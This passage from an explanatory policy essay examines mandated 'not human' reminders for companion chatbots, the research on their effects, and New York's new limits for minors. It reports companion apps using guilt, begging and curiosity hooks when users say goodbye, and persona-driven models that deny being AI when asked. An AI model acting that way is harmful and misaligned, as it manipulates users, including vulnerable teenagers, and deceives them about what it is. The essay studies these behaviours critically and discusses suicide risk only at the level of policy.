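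The nearest evidence from chatbots concerns warnings that people can ignore. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users a browser tool that checked each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and put a small label under it when something looked wrong. The tool recorded problems without showing the labels in the first week, then showed them in the second. Of the 45 users, 44 said the labels had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged replies that users questioned or checked rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, which was not statistically significant. They also did not chat less, as recorded exchanges rose from 3,171 to 3,503.

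The study had no comparison group, and the labels never asked anyone to stop, so the increase isn't evidence against break reminders. The study does show that a message can raise awareness without changing much else, but one participant reported becoming less emotional with the chatbot after seeing how often it flattered them. Anthropomorphism labels, which flagged replies where the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or relationships, were among the less popular. Users rated them helpful 42% of the time, compared with 80% for overconfidence labels.

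People who see the same warning repeatedly are likely to stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. Elangovan and colleagues tried to limit this by tying each label to a specific passage, because earlier research on security warnings had found that people stop paying attention to vague, repeated ones. New York's notice is that kind of warning, since it can be the same sentence every time. Someone who talks to a companion every day will see the opening notice 365 times a year. Most people will see the three-hour reminder less often, so it may stay effective longer, but the heaviest users will see it most often and may get used to it soonest.

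Operators could vary the wording or make users do something before they continue. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six such obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One obstacle hid each answer again after 15 seconds. All six made the tasks slower and more laborious, and participants changed how they worked to get around the constraints. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that reminders and lockouts on social media can reduce mindless scrolling but also annoy people. If a companion app annoys its users too much, they may switch to one that ignores the law.

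### What an interruption does to immersion

Even if hardly anyone stops chatting, the reminder might bring people out of the story for a moment. Users say a lot about what spoils a conversation, but they mostly describe clumsy behavior by the chatbot itself.

One person Guo and colleagues interviewed felt more immersed when a companion remembered things unprompted, because it seemed "like he is a real person." Another complained that a companion abandoned a life-or-death scene to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered. A third was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. The last two messages were accurate and kindly meant but unwelcome because they came at the wrong moment. A notice triggered by a timer has the same weakness, since it appears regardless of what is happening in the story.

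Alex Bores, the New York legislator, sees such a jolt as the purpose of the reminder. The same message can also break the immersion of someone writing an adventure with a fictional pirate. A timer can't identify the users who would be better off stopping, so the reminder disrupts everyone who sees it, though only those users stand to benefit.

The benefit also depends on whether breaking immersion has a lasting effect on attachment. The effect may be brief, as when a reader answers the phone and then returns to a novel. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. These users were presumably no longer immersed when they wrote about their experiences, but they still had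 these feelings.

A change in the companion's own behavior can be far more disruptive than a reminder. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it colder and more distant, the person felt rejected, grieved for it and quit entirely, despite knowing it wasn't human. Few lawmakers would want a reminder to cause that much distress, even if it ended use. A banner outside the conversation is gentler, and so probably easier to ignore.

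The character can also counteract the banner. For an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers wrote replies for a companion to give when users said goodbye, including "Please don't leave, I need you!" If a user gets that reply after deciding to take a break, a character they care about is begging them to stay after the banner asked them to stop.

Operators could make the reminders less disruptive to role-players without breaking either law. Both require a notice "at least every three hours," so an operator may show it earlier, for example when a scene ends or the user has been quiet for a few minutes. People are probably also more willing to stop then than in the middle of a scene.

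## How reminders might cause harm, and what has been proposed instead

Even a reminder that costs operators almost nothing may not be worth requiring if it harms users. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn of such harm in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Both worked on the study of Replika forum posts, which found strong attachment among people who knew that Replika was software. They argue that reminding such people could make them more attached or more distressed, and in rare cases suicidal. They did not test any reminders, so their evidence comes from research on related questions.

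### How a reminder might backfire

People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo says users believe that a non-human won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Decades of research show that sharing intimate details brings people closer. If a reminder makes users think about not being judged, they may confide more and grow more attached. They would also be giving private information to a company, which Campos-Castillo points out in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026) doesn't have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

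This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say reminders are unlikely to weaken attachment because users already know the chatbot isn't human. But if so, users also know that it won't gossip about them, and reminding them shouldn't make them confide more. Reminders could have that effect only by making users think about a fact they already know, which is how Alex Bores, the New York legislator, thinks they will weaken attachment.

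The evidence on whether people confide more in machines is mixed. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, notes that humanlike traits sometimes reduce self-disclosure to counseling chatbots, which supports Campos-Castillo. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues that found the reverse. Each of 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script of questions about topics such as work, health and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam.

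Participants wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it. The sample of 22 people was very small, but in the larger German experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students who believed their partner was an AI also wrote shorter answers. Neither experiment tested the situation that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, in which someone with an embarrassing secret is already close to a chatbot and is reminded that it isn't human.

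They also worry that reminders could make users sad. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get real support from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make someone who already feels isolated feel even more alone. The research does document this sadness, as with the person who felt sad about "venting to an AI." But these users were sad without a mandatory reminder, and nobody has measured how much sadness one would add.

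*Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026) includes some further evidence from Laestadius. Some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved so strangely that it broke the illusion. This shows how vulnerable some users are, but a sudden change in a companion's behavior is a much bigger shock than a banner from the company.

The wording probably matters a lot. Someone who believes their companion loves them would find the failed New York bill's wording, "unable to feel human emotion," much more upsetting than "you are not communicating with a human." The bill's wording would also be more likely to change that belief, so a message strong enough to weaken attachment may also be the most likely to hurt.

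The most serious concern is that a vulnerable person who is told that a chatbot isn't real in this world may try to leave this world to join the chatbot in another. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. She also cites *Washington Post* reporting on two teenagers who talked to chatbots regularly and died. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from online communities whose members try to move to alternate realities, and one such community on Reddit describes chatbots as a tool for doing this.

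These accounts contain no claim that a reminder played any part. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or stress and mental health problems caused both. Someone who hopes to join a chatbot in another reality has presumably already accepted that it isn't a person in this one.

An ordinary trial couldn't detect a harm this rare, so the lack of evidence isn't reassuring. If reminders led to one suicide attempt per 100,000 users, a trial would need to show them to about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such attempt. It would need many more people to establish that the reminder was the cause.

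### What the authors want, and the case of children

Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about being an AI and that the law should prohibit marketing that leaves this unclear. She and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when to show them. Other experts are less worried about reminders, and an American Psychological Association panel has encouraged developers to build them in.

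Laestadius points out that the research would be difficult because emotional crises are hard to recreate in a laboratory and studies of people in crisis are hard to get approved by an ethics board. Chatbot companies hold the best data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are. Operators covered by New York's law have had to show reminders since November 2025, so they could already compare the effects of different wordings, at least on outcomes more common than suicide.

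Possible harm to some adults doesn't settle whether children should get reminders. The argument against reminders assumes that users already know they are talking to an AI, and a seven-year-old may not. A reminder could benefit a young child by telling them something a long-term Replika user already knows.

The reply is weaker for teenagers, because they are more likely to know already that the chatbot is an AI, and because the deaths that Campos-Castillo cites were of young people. If she is right about the risk, California requires repeated reminders for the age group in which those deaths occurred. A disclosure at the start would tell a young child that the chatbot is an AI without interrupting a distressed teenager three hours into a conversation.

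### Changing the timing

One proposal is to time reminders according to the conversation instead of at fixed intervals. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a reminder may do less harm in a light conversation than when someone has come to the chatbot because they are lonely. They want researchers to work out when operators should pause reminders. New York already requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, so operators could use the same detection to withhold reminders during a crisis.

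New York's law has no exception to its reminder requirement for users in crisis. Adding one would mean relying on software to recognize distress, and the software would miss some people.

It is also unclear whether reminders should be avoided during emotional conversations. If people become attached while discussing their troubles, a reminder is most relevant then. A rule meant to prevent dependence might therefore require reminders in emotional conversations, where a rule meant to prevent distress would withhold them.

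### Changing what users can find out

Another option is to make the chatbot answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as a minimum for all conversational AI and distinguishes questions about identity from questions about a role. A companion could stay in character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it would have to say it is an AI when asked "Are you a human?"

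Gausen and colleagues prefer disclosure on request to regular reminders because it doesn't interrupt people who want immersion. It would have applied to Thongbue Wongbandue, who repeatedly asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. It doesn't help people who never ask, and it does very little for users who already know they are talking to an AI and are attached anyway.

Models also don't reliably say they are AI when asked. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each. When the instructions described an ordinary helpful assistant, most models nearly always said they were AI. When the instructions gave the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of them. Instructions never to admit to being an AI lowered the rate to below 1.5% for every model. Adding a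 line that told the model always to disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

The tests used single questions in English, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind today's best. But companion apps give models personas, so good behavior from a plain assistant is weak evidence that a companion will behave well. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat honesty about identity as a rule that a persona can't override, or adding filters that catch evasive answers.

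A notice could also tell users something they don't know, such as what the company wants the chatbot to achieve. This worked for the political chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but nobody appears to have tested it on people attached to a companion chatbot. Companies would also probably dispute the wording.

Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are not therapists* proposes regular disclaimers that a chatbot makes errors and is not a therapist, a person or a friend. "Not your friend" is a stronger statement than "not human", but it could distress someone with no other friends. The article also proposes time limits, erased chat histories and restrictions on risky topics, which go well beyond informing users.

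### Changing how the chatbot behaves

The best evidence that a chatbot's behavior affects attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a Llama model sought a relationship, which included joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experiences and showing interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They produced five versions by changing how much of the pattern they added or subtracted.

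The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Compared with the colder models, the warmer ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and the feeling of being understood by 10 points. Reliance and comfort with self-disclosure each rose by 2 to 3 points. People also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. They rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

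About 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending even as they liked the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 who had personal talks with a warm model instead of political talks with a cold one.

The effects on these ordinary adults were modest, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. The warmer models didn't make people detectably lonelier, more anxious or more depressed, but they didn't improve mental health either. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and overall the rate didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models.

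The results are still a problem for relying on notices. Although participants knew they were talking to an AI, the warmer models made them more inclined, by about 5 points, to think that AI systems really are conscious. A chatbot's behavior can create beliefs that a notice saying it is not human does not contradict.

The results also complicate attempts to make chatbots less warm. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm model and lower with the warmest one, which people seem to have found off-putting. A company that removed only the most gushing behavior could make people more likely to become attached to its chatbot.

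A narrower target is how the chatbot responds when someone tries to leave. Julian De Freitas and two colleagues tested six popular apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics.

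The researchers then had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 42 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
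| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.5 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 |

Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the other replies provoked some people into arguing back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Many of those who kept writing did so out of politeness, and about three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

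The experiment measured an extra minute or so with a new chatbot, so it can't show that such replies cause dependence. Users also often leave without saying goodbye. Between 11% and 23% of real conversations from three chatbots contained a goodbye, though more than half of the longest ones did. The case for a ban is strongest in those long conversations, and a ban would take nothing of value from the user.

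### New York's limits for minors

New York has gone further than reminders with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, operators may not offer minors a chatbot with any of twelve kinds of features, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The bill's sponsors, Bores and Kristen Gonzalez, had also promoted the reminder.

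Eight of them concern the relationship. The chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority
- present opinions or emotional appeals as its own
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions unprompted
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
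- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general may define

The other four cover encouraging suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexually explicit material. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

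The law would clearly forbid a companion chatbot from begging a teenager not to leave. It may not cover "I want to say one more thing," a reply that kept people chatting much longer in the experiment. That reply isn't obviously an emotional appeal, and the law's engagement rule applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. The limits on encouraging extra use that California dropped from SB 243 would have fit this reply better.

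Some of the restrictions could make chatbots less useful or even less safe. Read literally, the memory rule would stop a chatbot from considering suicidal thoughts that a teenager mentioned the day before. The evidence for this rule is also thin, since access to earlier chats mostly made no detectable difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The rule on fictional characters would apparently prevent a general assistant from playing Hamlet for a 16-year-old's English homework.

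Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several of the ban's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from The Business Council, a New York business group, gives the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." The memo criticizes an earlier draft, and legislators have since removed two provisions it opposed, a ban on words like "I" and "me" and a right for individuals to sue. The tutor example still applies because the final text prohibits personal opinions and flattery without defining either.

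The other main objection concerns age checks. The law covers nearly any generative chatbot that holds a conversation, with exceptions for internal business tools and for customer service, research and technical tools that can't stray from their purpose. Operators must remove the twelve features for every user in New York unless they have checked that the user is an adult, and they can't rely on the user's claim to be over 18. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adults who want the restricted features may have to prove their age.

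The Business Council warns that checking ages means collecting sensitive data about everyone. The law limits this risk somewhat by requiring operators to delete age data immediately after the check and to offer a method that either doesn't depend on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Without any check, though, a 14-year-old could get around the law by entering a false birthday.

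The permitted age checks come from New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. The trade group NetChoice has sued to block that law on First Amendment grounds, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). If the act's rules aren't in effect, the chatbot law sets its own standards for age checks.

The new law keeps the reminder requirement, but minors may see the reminder less often. The older law covers only systems that remember earlier sessions and ask unprompted emotional questions, and the new law will require operators to remove both features for minors. A company could then argue that its version for teenagers is no longer a companion under the older law and doesn't need to show the reminder.
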